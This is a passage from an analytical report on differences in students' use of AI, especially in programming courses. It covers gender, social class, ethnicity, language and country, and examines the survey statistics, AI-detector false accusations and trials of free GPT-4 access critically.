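The studies contradict one another less than their headlines suggest. Only Lepp and O'Brien and colleagues compare how much women and men choose to use AI for programming across a sizeable sample, and their results are compatible with a small gap. The evidence on how students judge AI is thin. In the German survey, nearly a third of the boys but none of the girls agreed that AI solutions are trustworthy, but this difference was not statistically significant. The finding about asking AI before a teammate was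 significant (p = 0.034), but it was one of two significant results among 19 questions, and chance alone would produce about one. The effect sizes also imply that these tests used about 59 answers, although 84 students took part.

### What happens when a teacher forbids AI

Nearly all the evidence so far compares women and men under existing conditions. Carvajal and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they changed the rules and observed how each group responded.

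The 595 Norwegian students were asked to imagine taking an eight-week course on environmental policy. A random half of the women and a random half of the men read that the professor explicitly allowed ChatGPT during coursework. The others read that the professor forbade it. All the students then said how likely they were to use ChatGPT throughout the course. The table gives the share who answered "likely" or "very likely".

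| | ChatGPT allowed | ChatGPT forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 82.8% | 45.6% |
| Men | 87.3% | 66.7% |
| Gap | 4.5 points | 21.1 points |

When the professor allowed ChatGPT, the gap between women's and men's intended use was small and not significant. The ban reduced women's intended use by 37 points and men's by 21, which widened the gap by about 17 points. A rough confidence interval for that increase runs from 3 to 30 points, so the ban very probably affected women more, but how much more is uncertain.

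The women with the best school grades reacted most strongly to the professor's policy. Hardly any of them intended to use ChatGPT under a ban, but when the professor allowed it they intended to use it as much as the men did. This is the study's best-known result but also its least secure. Only 145 women reported a valid grade, which leaves about 15 for each combination of the five grade bands and two versions of the course, and Carvajal and colleagues had not planned the analysis by grades in advance.

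The students were also predicting what they would do in an imaginary course, and women may be less willing to admit that they would break a rule. Carvajal and colleagues made the survey anonymous to reduce this problem, and argue that such reluctance would not easily explain why the gap depends on grades. Their result gets some support from what happened after the school, NHH, published clear guidelines on AI in December 2023. Among students surveyed before then, men were more likely than women to use AI all the time, but among those surveyed in 2024 they were not. The 2024 group was smaller and made up of different students, so the guidelines may not be the reason for the change.

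Carvajal and colleagues conclude that bans can unintentionally hold women back, and that explicit permission closes the gap. But the gap under a ban can also be read as a difference in who would break the rule, and two thirds of the men said they probably would. A teacher who has good reasons to forbid AI in an exercise could also close the gap by enforcing the ban. The experiment provides the clearest evidence against bans that teachers can't enforce, which are common with programming homework.

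### Why women might use AI less

Researchers have suggested several causes, and most of the evidence for them comes from the same Norwegian survey. When Carvajal and colleagues controlled for students' backgrounds and their attitudes to and experiences of AI, the 15-point gap in regular use shrank to less than one point. These factors may not fully explain the gap because, as they point out, the attitudes could be results of using AI as well as reasons for using it. For example, people who use a tool every day tend to find it easy and enjoyable.

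Worry about cheating is the most popular explanation. In Norway, 64% of men but 50% of women disagreed that using ChatGPT to help with assignments is equivalent to cheating. For using it as a learning aid, the figures were 88% and 77%. According to Poznań University of Economics and Business, Rembrand Koning, who worked on the combined analysis, suspects that women fear others will see their use of AI as cheating or as a sign of incompetence. The Kenyan entrepreneurs had no teacher to accuse them of cheating, so if women are worried about other people's opinions, the worry can't be only about academic rules.

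The response to rules seems to be a separate cause, because the ban's extra effect on women stayed about the same when Carvajal and colleagues controlled for views on cheating and the other attitudes. They suggest that women may be more inclined to follow rules, and that top students may care more about what their professors think of them, but they did not test either idea directly. Still, this is the only proposed cause for which there is a randomised experiment, though the experiment used an imaginary course rather than a real one.

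Women were also less confident in their prompts. Carvajal and colleagues showed the students an optical illusion and asked them to write a prompt that would get ChatGPT to name it. Some 81% of the men had at least some confidence in their prompt, compared with 60% of the women. The researchers then ran each prompt 50 times. Men's prompts produced the right name 37% of the time and women's 28%, so part of the difference in confidence matched a difference in results, although some students may have recognised the illusion. Among students with the best grades, women did at least as well as men (46% against 39%). These women also used AI relatively little, and a lack of skill is unlikely to be the reason.

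Men were also more persistent. If ChatGPT did not give them what they wanted at first, 71% of men would try at least twice more, compared with 55% of women. In each group, 63% trusted a sample answer from ChatGPT.

Prior programming experience doesn't seem to explain much of the gap in AI use between women and men. O'Brien and colleagues found slightly higher use among less experienced programmers, so if women start a course with less experience, they should, if anything, use AI more. Lepp found no significant difference by programming experience. Familiarity with AI is a more plausible explanation. In the Copilot course, women reported less familiarity with language models than men did (2.15 against 2.52), a difference just short of significance. But people become familiar with AI by using it, so the difference in familiarity partly reflects the difference in use.

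The right remedy depends on the cause. A student who is afraid of breaking a rule needs a clear rule, while one who doubts her skill needs practice. A researcher on the combined analysis told Charter that separating the explanations would take an experiment. Nobody appears to have run one with programming students.

### Whether using less AI is a disadvantage

Whether women's lower use of AI is a problem, as much of this research treats it, depends on what AI does for the people who use it. The trial of coding agents by Balepur and colleagues shows that a tool can improve students' programs while the students understand less of them.

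Suppose, in the model from the first section, that regular use is 15 percentage points more common among men than women, as in Norway, and that it raises independent exam performance by 0.2 standard deviations. Women would then fall behind on average by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 standard deviations, which no teacher would notice. If regular use lowered performance by the same amount, women would be ahead by 0.03. Even an effect of 0.8 standard deviations would move the averages apart by only 0.12. A use gap of this size can matter a great deal to the students concerned while barely changing the average difference between women and men.

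Direct evidence on learning is mixed. Lepp found no significant relationship between how often people used AI and their test scores, but the scores were unlikely to show a difference in learning because participants took the tests at home and averaged above 9.7 out of 10. In the shorter course, people who did not use AI completed about twice as many optional exercises as those who did.

In *Does AI Help or Hurt Learning?*, Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) randomly assigned 572 people to study an unfamiliar topic with web browsing only, AI assistance or AI guidance, then gave everyone an exam without AI. On average, AI made no difference. Women with high grades appeared to gain the most from AI guidance, while the effects on men and on students with low grades were weaker and sometimes negative.

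The same women were also the least likely to paste practice questions straight into the chatbot, and students who did this tended to get worse exam results. High-achieving women who avoid AI may be missing a benefit, since they seem to learn well with it. But they may learn well with it because they hand over less of the work, and advice simply to use AI more could weaken that habit. Franco and colleagues describe their analysis of prompts as exploratory, and the students were not learning programming.

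Employers may value experience with AI whether or not it helped anyone learn. Carvajal and colleagues asked 1,143 Norwegian managers to rate invented job candidates. Women with top grades scored 7.6% higher if their profile listed expertise in generative AI instead of Microsoft Office. Comparable men gained no such advantage. The managers were judging a line on a profile, which a student could earn in one well-designed course without using AI for every assignment.

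The most immediate disadvantage may be in marks. In a hypothetical programming course that forbids AI but grades projects done at home, AI adds 10 points to a project mark and nobody detects it. If students behaved as the Norwegians said they would, cheating would raise the men's average by 6.7 points and the women's by 4.6. Women would then average about 2 points less than men, even if they had learned as much or more.

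## Do income, ethnicity and family background affect who uses AI?

Richer students in Britain took up AI sooner than poorer ones. Nearly all students there now use it, and social classes differ mostly in what they use it for. American surveys give conflicting results, ethnicity doesn't follow the same pattern as income, and very few of the figures come from computing students.

### How the class gap has moved in Britain

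The Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a think tank, has published a survey of undergraduates' use of AI every year since 2024. In the first, which covered 1,250 students, 58% of those from the most privileged backgrounds used AI to help with assessments, compared with 51% of those from the least privileged, according to Times Higher Education's *Privileged students ‘more likely to use ChatGPT’ on assessments* (2024). Josh Freeman, who wrote HEPI's report, said there were not yet "enormous differences" but that the gap seemed to be widening.

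A year later, 88% of students used AI for assessments. *Student Generative AI Survey 2025* (Freeman, 2025) compared students by social grade, a British classification based on the occupation of a household's main earner. In the higher grades, broadly managerial and professional households, 10% of students had used AI for none of the listed assessment tasks. In the lower grades, where the main earner does manual work or is unemployed, 14% had used it for none. The gap in AI use was therefore 4 points, down from 7, although Freeman wrote that the digital divide appeared to have widened. Neither trend is certain, because the sampling error on a gap like this is about 4 points either way, and the earlier gap was between the most and least privileged students, while the 2025 gap divides all students by social grade.

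By December 2025, 95% of undergraduates used AI. In *Student Generative AI Survey 2026*, Stephenson and Armstrong (2026) surveyed 1,054 undergraduates and reported significant class differences in three uses. Students from higher social grades were more likely than those from lower grades to use AI to generate text (59% against 51%), analyse data (19% against 13%) and write code (20% against 13%).

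The 7-point coding gap matters most for computing. The overall percentages imply that about 60% of the students were in the higher grades, which would give this gap a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2 to 12 points. After a Bonferroni correction for the question's 14 answer options, the coding gap would be close to the threshold for statistical significance, and the other two gaps would be well short of it.

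However, these students came from all subjects, and the coding gap could arise because students from the higher grades are more likely to take subjects that involve programming. Suppose that 70% of students in such subjects and 10% of everyone else use AI to write code, whatever their background. The share of students taking programming subjects would have to be almost 12 percentage points larger in the higher grades to produce the whole gap. A difference that large seems unlikely, but a smaller one could explain part of the gap.

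Stephenson and Armstrong don't know what causes the class differences, and point out that cost can't always be the barrier because ChatGPT has a free version. Only 17% of all the students surveyed said the price of AI tools put them off, while 42% worried about being accused of cheating. In *Ensuring AI literacy for all*, Anyogu and McEvoy suggest that families pass on the knowledge of how to use AI, so that a student whose parent uses it at work and talks about it at home is already familiar with it on arriving at university. This is plausible, but HEPI did not ask about parents' use of AI.

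### Using AI to learn or to get the work done

A second British survey, which the higher education website Wonkhe (2026) carried out in February and March, asked more about how students use AI. Dickinson reports in *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* that it covered 1,055 students at 52 institutions. Students eligible for means-tested funding, which depends on family income, were 9 percentage points less likely than other students to use AI on assessed work.

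Among students who used AI, 17% of eligible students and 32% of the others used it mainly to understand concepts or materials. For eligible students, the most common use was planning, structuring and producing work. First-generation students were twice as likely as others to say that AI helped them produce work but not learn. The largest gap was between types of school. 66% of students from private or grammar schools agreed that AI helped them learn more effectively, compared with 34% of those from state schools and further education colleges. These are students' opinions of their own learning, which can be badly wrong.

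Lack of time may be one reason for the difference. Among AI users, 40% of students eligible for bursaries said deadlines were a major factor in how they used it, compared with 17% of those who weren't eligible. Dickinson connects this to paid work and caring responsibilities. In the HEPI survey, 12% of students without a job had no interest in AI tools, compared with 1% to 9% of those with jobs, depending on their hours. So having less money might push students towards AI by leaving them less time, even as it makes them more cautious.

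Dickinson offers two explanations for that caution. Poorer students may have more to lose, since a misconduct charge is worse for someone who can't afford to repeat a year. Or they may be less interested in AI and more intent on getting through their degree in their own way. He thinks students' written comments support the second explanation, but admits that the data are inconclusive.

Whether disadvantaged students are clearer than others about acceptable AI use depends on how disadvantage is measured. Eligible students were more likely than others to call the line between acceptable and unacceptable use completely clear (38% against 28%). But first-generation students were 11 percentage points more likely than other students to find it unclear, and students from state schools and colleges were 15 points more likely to do so than privately educated ones. Wonkhe's *Appendix* (2026) gives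 these results without subgroup sizes or significance tests, so some of the contradictions may be due to chance, and the exact percentages deserve little weight.

When Wonkhe asked how students would redesign their assessments, 18% of eligible students wanted practical, applied formats, compared with 4% of the others. Dickinson argues that such assessments would make AI use irrelevant, because students would have to show what they can do. This argument doesn't work for programming. One student proposed building a working software application, which a coding agent can do for its user.

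### Why American surveys disagree

In the United States, first-generation students were at first less likely to have heard of these tools. In a survey of 2,365 students by WGU Labs, an affiliate of the online Western Governors University, 72% knew about ChatGPT and similar tools, but awareness was 12 percentage points lower among first-generation students. Use also differed among first-generation students who knew of ChatGPT. In another WGU Labs survey, about 20% of those at four-year or mainly online institutions had used it, compared with only 10% of those at community colleges.

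The largest American survey also found that poorer students used AI less. About 53,000 undergraduates answered the questions on AI in the University of California's *AI Use at UC* (2024). Among those with a Pell Grant, a federal grant for students with low incomes, 61% had used AI for their studies, compared with 68% of the others. Sampling error is negligible in a survey this large, but some of the gap could be due to differences in what the two groups study. Women used AI less than men by at least 7 points overall, but by only 3 points within engineering. The university did not publish a similar comparison for Pell recipients.

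By contrast, the *2026 Generative AI Use and Perceptions Student Survey* (2026) from St. Olaf College, a small liberal arts college in Minnesota, found that 23% of first-generation students used AI often or very often, compared with 13% of all students. Only 34% of those invited took part (529 students), and the college didn't report how many were first-generation. If 100 were, the 23% figure would have a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. The college listed only the groups with higher use, and international students had the highest rate, at 37%. If many first-generation students were also international, that could explain some of their heavier use.

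| Survey | Disadvantaged group | Compared with | Measure of use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HEPI, published 2024 | Least privileged | Most privileged | Any use for assessments | 51% v 58% |
| HEPI, December 2024 | Lower social grades | Higher social grades | Any use for assessments | 86% v 90% |
| HEPI, December 2025 | Lower social grades | Higher social grades | AI for writing code | 13% v 20% |
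| Wonkhe, 2026 | Eligible for means-tested funding | Not eligible | Use on assessed work | 9 points lower |
| University of California, 2024 | Pell Grant recipients | Other students | Any use for study | 61% v 68% |
| St. Olaf College, 2026 | First-generation students | All students | Frequent use | 23% v 13% |

St. Olaf is the exception in the table, and its row is the only one that compares frequent use. One group can have both more people who never use AI and more who use it often than another. Suppose 35% of first-generation students never use AI and 23% use it often, compared with 26% and 11% of their classmates. First-generation students would then be 9 points behind in a survey of any use but 12 points ahead in a survey of frequent use.

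Having a low income is also different from having parents without a degree, although many students are in both groups. The survey date matters too. In 2024 a third of the Californian students had never used AI, so surveys that asked whether students had used it at all partly measured who had heard about it first. The institution may matter even more. In 2026, 28% of students at St. Olaf had never used AI, while only about 5% of British undergraduates were not using it.

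Even the wording of the question can change the result a great deal. In the HEPI survey, 94% of students had used AI for assessed work. In Wonkhe's survey, 57% of students who very often found their course stimulating reported doing so, compared with 74% of those who rarely found it stimulating. HEPI counted anyone who had ever used AI for at least one task on a list. These tasks included asking AI to explain a concept, which some students may not think of as using AI on an assignment.

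### Ethnicity

Asian students used AI more than most other groups in nearly every survey. In HEPI's first survey, they were the group most likely to use it. At the University of California, 72% of Asian students had used it, compared with 56% of students from underrepresented groups.

Deng, Liu and Zhai (2025), in *Understanding University Students' Use of Generative AI*, studied 363 students at one American public university. They combined five questions, including how often and how long students used AI, into one score. Asian students averaged 3.34, Black students 2.71 and White students 2.69. Students in later years and those whose first language wasn't English also used AI more, which explained part of the gap between Asian and White students. When Deng and colleagues allowed for both, the gap remained significant, but a rough calculation from their published statistics suggests it fell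 from 0.65 to about 0.3 points.

Black students in the same survey used AI about as much as White students but said it helped their academic performance more (4.17 against 3.58). This difference could easily be a false positive, because the survey included only 23 Black students and the result (p = 0.031) was one of many comparisons.

Recent surveys have found that Black students use AI more than White students. Dickinson, in *Black and Asian students use AI most carefully*, found in the detailed tables of the 2026 HEPI survey that 51% of Black students relied more on AI than on traditional sources such as textbooks, compared with 33% of White students. In the United States, TheGrio (2026) reported that Black and Hispanic teenagers were more likely to use AI chatbots.

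Social class can't explain the British difference, because Black students in the HEPI sample were more likely than any other ethnic group to come from the higher social grades. Many of them studied in London, where students of all backgrounds lean towards AI, but Dickinson estimates that this accounts for only about 3 of the 18 points. He based this estimate on published tables, not a statistical model of individual students. The question was also about the balance between AI and other sources, so a student who rarely opens a textbook could lean towards AI without using it much.

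Dickinson suggests that Black students turn to AI because they get too little support elsewhere. They were more likely to say they used it for help outside study hours and for a wider range of material.

He also argues, from Wonkhe's survey, that the groups who use AI most are the most careful with it. When deciding how to use AI on an assignment, 94% of Black students considered the guidelines, compared with only 36% of White students. These figures are hard to reconcile with Wonkhe's class analysis, in which 61% of students from professional and managerial families and 85% of those from lower-occupation families considered the guidelines. If at least 61% of all students considered them, White students could make up no more than about 61% of the sample, even if every other student considered them. The percentages may be based on different groups of students, for example if only one set includes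 those who don't use AI.

Dickinson's warning about punishment holds even if Black students are no more careful than anyone else. If a detector wrongly accuses a fixed share of students who used AI within the rules, the groups that use AI most will face the most false accusations.

Students who use AI more don't necessarily understand it better. *Beyond the Digital Divide*, a conference paper from April 2026, covers more than 700 undergraduates at a large American public university. Black and Hispanic students showed less conceptual understanding of AI than White students, while Asian and Pacific Islander students had more technical knowledge. If Black students now use AI more, as the British figures suggest, a university that looks only at use could overlook students who need teaching about AI.

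### What is known about computing students

No large survey seems to break down AI use by income or ethnicity among computing students alone. The closest is the Data Buddies Survey from the North American Computing Research Association (CRA), which covered 158 institutions between October 2024 and January 2025, but CRA's report has no figures on AI use. About 32% of the undergraduates who answered the question were first-generation students, which CRA defines as those whose parents had no bachelor's degree. A gap in AI use between first-generation students and others would therefore affect nearly a third of a class with the same makeup. The report's ethnicity table may contain errors. For example, it lists 46% of non-binary undergraduates as Black, compared with 13% of women.

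Tadimalla and Maher have studied identity and AI in programming directly, but with very few students. Their first paper on this, written with Dhamani, *An Exploratory Study on the Impact of AI tools*, describes three students who used ChatGPT for Java exercises in 2023. A Black first-generation student with little experience of AI asked unclear questions and still hadn't solved the hardest exercise after 26 minutes. A White student who was not first-generation, and also had little experience of AI, submitted ChatGPT's solution after 8 minutes. He said finishing the exercises this way had not helped him learn, but explaining the code in the interview afterwards had.

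A difference in prior preparation could explain this contrast, since the first student was taking his second programming course and the other his third. It would therefore be wrong to attribute it to ethnicity or family background.

*Who Benefits from AI-Assisted Programming?* (Tadimalla and Maher, 2026) studied about 50 students. Before they started, White and Asian men rated their confidence in programming at 3.9 out of 5 and White women at 3.7, while the other two main groups averaged 3.0 to 3.1. All the students could use GPT-3.5, so the study can't show who would choose to use AI. Its quiz gains are also too uncertain to rank the groups.

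Tadimalla and Maher counted Asian women as members of an underrepresented minority but Asian men as part of the majority, so their comparisons between women are not equivalent to those between men. Nine of the 11 women in the minority group were first-generation students, compared with two of the seven White women, so the comparison cannot separate ethnicity from family background.

The Raspberry Pi Foundation's *Insights into students' attitudes to using AI tools in programming education* reports that students from more privileged backgrounds said using AI for programming tasks should count as cheating, while less privileged students disagreed. The researchers stressed that none of the group differences were statistically significant, and asked others to repeat the study. If the result holds up, the two groups might behave differently in a course with vague rules while both believing they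 are being honest.

### What pupils learn before university

Some of these differences may begin at school. In the 2026 HEPI survey, a third of undergraduates said they had not used generative AI at school. Science, technology, engineering and mathematics students had the most experience, with 59% having used it there. Stephenson and Armstrong don't report this by social class, but school background seems to matter for confidence. In Wonkhe's survey, 79% of privately educated students said they would feel confident explaining their AI use to a tutor, compared with 60% of those from state schools and colleges.

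Access to computing lessons also varies greatly. Xiao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Teachers Dream of GenAI Widening Educational (In)equality?*, compare three school systems. Taiwan makes information technology compulsory from middle school and includes AI in it. In the United States, states and districts decide what to teach, and pupils meet most AI concepts in optional computer science courses. South African schools teach only basic digital skills up to grade 9. After that, pupils can choose between two computing subjects, but access is very unequal between elite schools and poorly resourced ones. Pupils who are never offered a computing course may miss lessons on how to question an AI tool's answers.

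Xiao and colleagues interviewed 30 teachers, ten from each of three places, about how AI would affect inequality. The teachers taught pupils about AI to make up for gaps in digital skills and access to resources, but feared AI would also create new inequalities through unfair shortcuts in college admissions and overreliance on the tools. They said their efforts could not overcome poor equipment, a lack of training and social disapproval of AI.

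Xiao and colleagues chose teachers who already taught pupils about generative AI and had a particular interest in inequality, so their pupils probably get more guidance than many others do. The teachers' proposals included school innovation centres that would share resources with other schools, and government AI courses for parents and communities. If families pass on much of what students know about AI, as Anyogu and McEvoy suggest, courses for parents could help pupils who have nobody at home to ask.

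## How do language, country and disability affect what students get from AI?

In the survey by Deng and colleagues, students whose first language wasn't English used AI more than other students. But they may not benefit from it as much, because AI models work better in some languages than in others. A student's country or disability can also affect which tools they can use and how well those tools work.

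### Why a model can work worse in some languages

Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of it in English. Prather, Leinonen and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Programming Language Barrier*, note that Arabic makes up less than 1% of Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that supplies much of the training text for many models. A model trained on less Arabic is more likely to misunderstand questions or give poor explanations in that language.

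The same text also takes more tokens in some languages than in others. A tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, has a fixed vocabulary that developers usually build from mostly English text, so a common English word can be a single token while an Amharic word may be split into many. *The African Language Tax* (Somide, 2026) compared translations of the same sentences and found that, with GPT-5's tokenizer, the median African language needed 1.88 times as many tokens as English and Amharic needed 7.4 times as many.

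The gap in token counts between English and some other languages has shrunk. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) found that Hindi needed 4.78 times as many tokens as English with GPT-4's tokenizer but only 1.57 times as many with GPT-4o's. For Santali, another Indian language, the ratio rose from 12.8 to 13.7.

Extra tokens make answers slower, use up credits sooner and fill the context window faster. The effect is smaller in programming, because code takes the same number of tokens whatever language the student speaks. For example, an exchange in English with 800 tokens of code and 400 tokens of question and explanation takes 1,200 tokens. The same exchange would take about 1,430 tokens in Hindi and about 3,760 in Amharic. The free ChatGPT plan's 27,000-token context window in mid-2026 would hold at most 22 such exchanges in English and seven in Amharic, though the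 models now on that plan may use a different tokenizer.

English is not always the best language for prompting a model to write code. In *A Study on the Impact of Natural Language Differences in Prompts*, Tokumasu, Kondo and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same problems in English, Japanese and Chinese. For the stronger models, including GPT-4o, accuracy differed by 2.7 to 15.6 percentage points between the best and worst languages, depending on the set of problems. Translating problems into English usually raised these models' accuracy on one contest site but lowered it on AtCoder, a Japanese site whose problems are longer and more like stories.

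Tokumasu and colleagues examined 50 model failures on story-like problems and traced 20 of them to the story. In one problem, two people want A and B slices of a cake cut into 16, and neither may take two adjacent slices. A program only has to check that A and B are each at most 8. The model's program also required that no more than 8 slices be left over, so it would wrongly reject a request for three slices each, which leaves 10.

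Afrin, Midolo and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *Large Language Models for Code Generation from Multilingual Prompts*, using 460 tasks that native speakers had checked in Chinese, Hindi, Spanish and Italian. English prompts did not always produce the most correct code, but the comments in the code often mixed English with the language of the prompt.

Language may affect a model's comments and explanations more than its code, because the model has to write them in the student's language. *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering* (2026) reports that the share of one model's code comments that were correct fell from 81% in English to 11% in Chinese. A student could get a useless explanation even when the program works.

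Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. The strongest current models have nearly closed the language gap, at least for general knowledge. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* gives each model's score in a language as a percentage of its score in English. The table compares the company's strongest listed model with its smallest.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
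|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% |
| Arabic | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% |

If the small model answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, it would answer about 78% correctly in Yoruba. If the smaller model on ChatGPT's free plan follows the same pattern, students who can't pay also face a larger language gap. But a model that does well on general knowledge questions in Yoruba could still explain a programming error badly in that language.

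### Learning to program in one's own language

The first studies with students used much weaker models. In *Need a Programming Exercise Generated in Your Native Language*, Jordan, Ly and Soosai Raj (2024) asked GPT-3.5 to write introductory exercises in four languages. The exercises in English, Spanish and Vietnamese mostly made sense, but most of those in Tamil did not.

Prather and colleagues studied prompts that students wrote in early 2024. The students saw a task, such as shifting every letter of a word by a given number, and had to write a prompt that would make a model produce a working program. Twenty-one of 22 Portuguese speakers solved the first task, as did all 12 Chinese speakers who tried it, but only 27 of 42 Arabic speakers did. Of the prompts written in the students' own language, 18% of those in Portuguese, 15% in Chinese and 5% in Arabic produced a correct program.

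Language may not be the only reason for the difference. The Chinese speakers were postgraduates, and the Arabic speakers generated Java while the others generated Python. The success rate per prompt also falls when students keep trying after a failure. Prather and colleagues describe the Arabic-speaking group as 34 students but count 42 who attempted the first task.

Many students said they could express themselves better in their own language but that ChatGPT understood English better. Others were used to programming in English. One Chinese speaker found that writing in English was slower but made the prompts more accurate, because it forced the student to organise the request.

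In *Leveraging LLM Tutoring Systems for Non-Native English Speakers in Introductory CS Courses*, Villegas Molina, Montalvo and colleagues (2024) studied 61 non-native and 109 native English speakers at an American university who could use a guardrailed tutor based on GPT-3.5. Some of the non-native speakers liked being able to ask for help without speaking perfect English. One wrote that "it's easier to type than to speak".

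Similar shares of the two groups signed up (61% and 63%), but non-native speakers who signed up asked fewer questions on average (7.3 against 9.8). The difference was statistically significant, but the test treated questions from the same student as independent, which they aren't, so a few heavy users could have produced it.

Only 9% of the non-native speakers' questions were in a language other than English. The tutor answered everything in English until Villegas Molina and colleagues asked its developer to change this. Many students had also never learned the computing terms in their first language. Better models won't solve that problem for students who have only heard terms like "inheritance" and "loop" in English lectures.

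None of these studies tested whether students learn more when they use AI in their own language. Older research that Prather and colleagues cite suggests that students enjoy learning programming in their native language but do not achieve more. If that holds for AI, the main benefit of using it in their own language may be that more students are willing to ask for help.

### When a detector accuses an honest student

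Non-native English writers may also be more likely to be falsely accused of using AI. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven AI-text detectors on essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. According to *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled more than half of these essays as AI-generated but made almost no mistakes with essays by American eighth-graders. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025) reports that one detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays.

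This is probably because many detectors measure how predictable the wording is. Language models tend to choose predictable words, as do people with a limited vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT reword the essays. Detectors flagged fewer of the TOEFL essays after it made them sound more like a native speaker's, and more of the American essays after it simplified them. This is stronger evidence than the comparison between the two groups of writers, who differed in much more than their first language. It also means that an honest student could use AI to avoid suspicion.

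Later tests suggest the problem is less uniform. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection company Turnitin reported after the 2023 study that its tool's false-positive rate differed significantly between native and non-native writers only on texts under 300 words. *Different Time, Different Language* (2026) reports that non-native speakers of Czech wrote less predictably than native speakers, so the explanation for English does not apply to every language.

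How often non-native English speakers' writing is wrongly flagged as AI depends heavily on the detector. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 openly available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT existed. The share of manuscripts flagged ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the detector. After professional editors improved the English, one detector's false positive rate fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, but another's rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The study had no native speakers for comparison, so it is better evidence that detectors are unreliable than that they are biased against non-native speakers.

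Detectors for code also have uneven error rates, but the known difference is between programming languages. *From Tokens to Files* (2026) reports a false-alarm rate in the worst language about ten times the overall rate. A course that teaches a less common language could therefore have many more false accusations than would be expected from the advertised rate.

Teachers don't reliably detect AI code either. In *Student Mastery or AI Deception* (2023), instructors and teaching assistants judged 32 solutions to programming assignments. They recognised about 69% of the AI solutions and wrongly flagged 22% of the students' own. In a class of 200 where 20 students hand in AI code, markers with those error rates would catch about 14 of them and accuse about 40 innocent students. These results don't compare native and non-native speakers, so they can't show whether non-native speakers face more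 false accusations over code as well as essays.

### Blocks, prices and equipment

Students in some countries can't easily use the best-known tools. Xie, Li and Cheng (2025), in *Between Regulation and Accessibility*, interviewed 15 undergraduates at one of China's most prestigious universities in summer 2024, when government restrictions blocked ChatGPT there. Some students bought VPNs, which route internet traffic through another country. Others borrowed accounts or paid intermediaries on social media, although one student doubted that these services connected to the real ChatGPT. Another student shared an account with a boyfriend studying abroad, but lost access when they broke up.

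Two men studying computer science had legal access to ChatGPT through internships in the AI industry and exchange studies in the United States. Two women studying philosophy and medicine had never used it. Four students are too few to establish a gender gap, but their cases show that access can depend on contacts and opportunities as well as money.

All 15 students had used Chinese tools. Xie and colleagues compared three Chinese models with three global ones and found no significant overall difference in performance, although the Chinese models did better in Chinese. Blocking a tool doesn't necessarily leave students with a worse one, but it can still put them at a disadvantage if their course materials are written for people who know the blocked tool or if future employers expect them to know it.

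A price in dollars is a bigger burden where incomes are lower. A $20 monthly subscription takes 1% of a $2,000 monthly income and 10% of a $200 one. It also becomes more expensive for local students whenever their currency falls against the dollar.

Universities that run their own tutor usually pay by the token, so language affects their costs too. Arimbur and colleagues estimated the monthly cost of a service that handles 100,000 conversations. With GPT-4o, it would cost about 57,000 rupees in English and 284,000 in Odia, an Indian language. With Sarvam 105B, an Indian model, it would cost about 3,600 rupees in English and 5,100 in Odia. A university could therefore save more by choosing the cheaper model than by making everyone write in English, if its answers are good enough, which the estimate does not cover.

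Students also need a suitable computer and a reliable connection. Those with weak laptops could gain the most from an agent that runs on a company's computers, but OpenAI leaves its agent of this kind, Codex Cloud, out of its two cheapest plans.

*A comparative study of student perceptions on generative AI in programming education* (Oyelere and Aruleba, 2025) surveyed 322 university students in Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa. Attitudes to AI tools varied significantly by country and level of education, so the region can't be treated as uniform. But the survey was online, so it probably missed the students with the worst internet connections.

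### What happened when a course offered GPT-4 for free

The most direct test of free access in poorer countries is a randomised trial in Code in Place, a free online programming course from Stanford University, reported in *The GPT Surprise* (Nie, Chandak and colleagues, 2024). In spring 2023, when free users of ChatGPT had only GPT-3.5, the trial offered GPT-4 to a random 60% of the 5,831 learners who were still active after the first week. These learners received an email and saw a new button on the course website, along with an explanation of the tool's benefits and risks. Only 14.2% of them used GPT-4 through the course before an optional exam.

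The table shows how many learners took the exam. The second row covers countries with a low score on the United Nations Human Development Index, which combines health, education and standard of living.

| Learners | Offered GPT-4 | Not offered GPT-4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All countries | 44.1% of 3,581 | 48.4% of 2,250 | −4.3 points |
| Countries with low human development | 42.3% of 111 | 27.5% of 69 | +14.8 points |

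The overall fall in participation remained significant after a Bonferroni correction (p = 0.020), and homework completion fell by a similar amount. The people who used GPT-4 are very unlikely to have caused the whole fall, because they were a small share of the group. 62% of them took the exam, and for them to account for the whole fall, 93% would have had to take it without the offer. More likely, the offer itself discouraged some learners who never opened the tool.

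Nie and colleagues suggest that the announcement may have made learners worry about programming jobs, or doubt themselves because a machine could do the exercises easily. Some may also have left to learn with ChatGPT directly. The trial can't distinguish between these explanations.

Among exam-takers, the group with access averaged 87.0 and the other group 86.1. To estimate how much users gained, Nie and colleagues assumed that the offer of access could change scores only for learners who used the tool. About 20% of the exam-takers with access had used it, so if they account for the whole 0.9-point difference, they gained about 4.5 points each. A second estimate, which used a statistical model to predict the scores of people who skipped the exam, was a gain of 6.86 points (90% confidence interval 0.3 to 14.1), which is not significant after correction for multiple tests.

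The offer also changed who took the exam, so the exam-takers in the two groups may not be comparable. If the offer mainly discouraged weaker learners from taking it, the remaining exam-takers would have a higher average score even if the tool taught them nothing. The second estimate is meant to correct for this, but it relies on predicted scores for more than half of the learners.

In poorer countries, 47 of 111 learners with AI access took the exam, compared with 19 of 69 without. The difference has raised hopes that free AI could narrow a gap, but it is not statistically significant after correction for the study's 15 tests (p = 0.680). Before correction, the p-value is 0.045, and the confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.6 to 29 percentage points.

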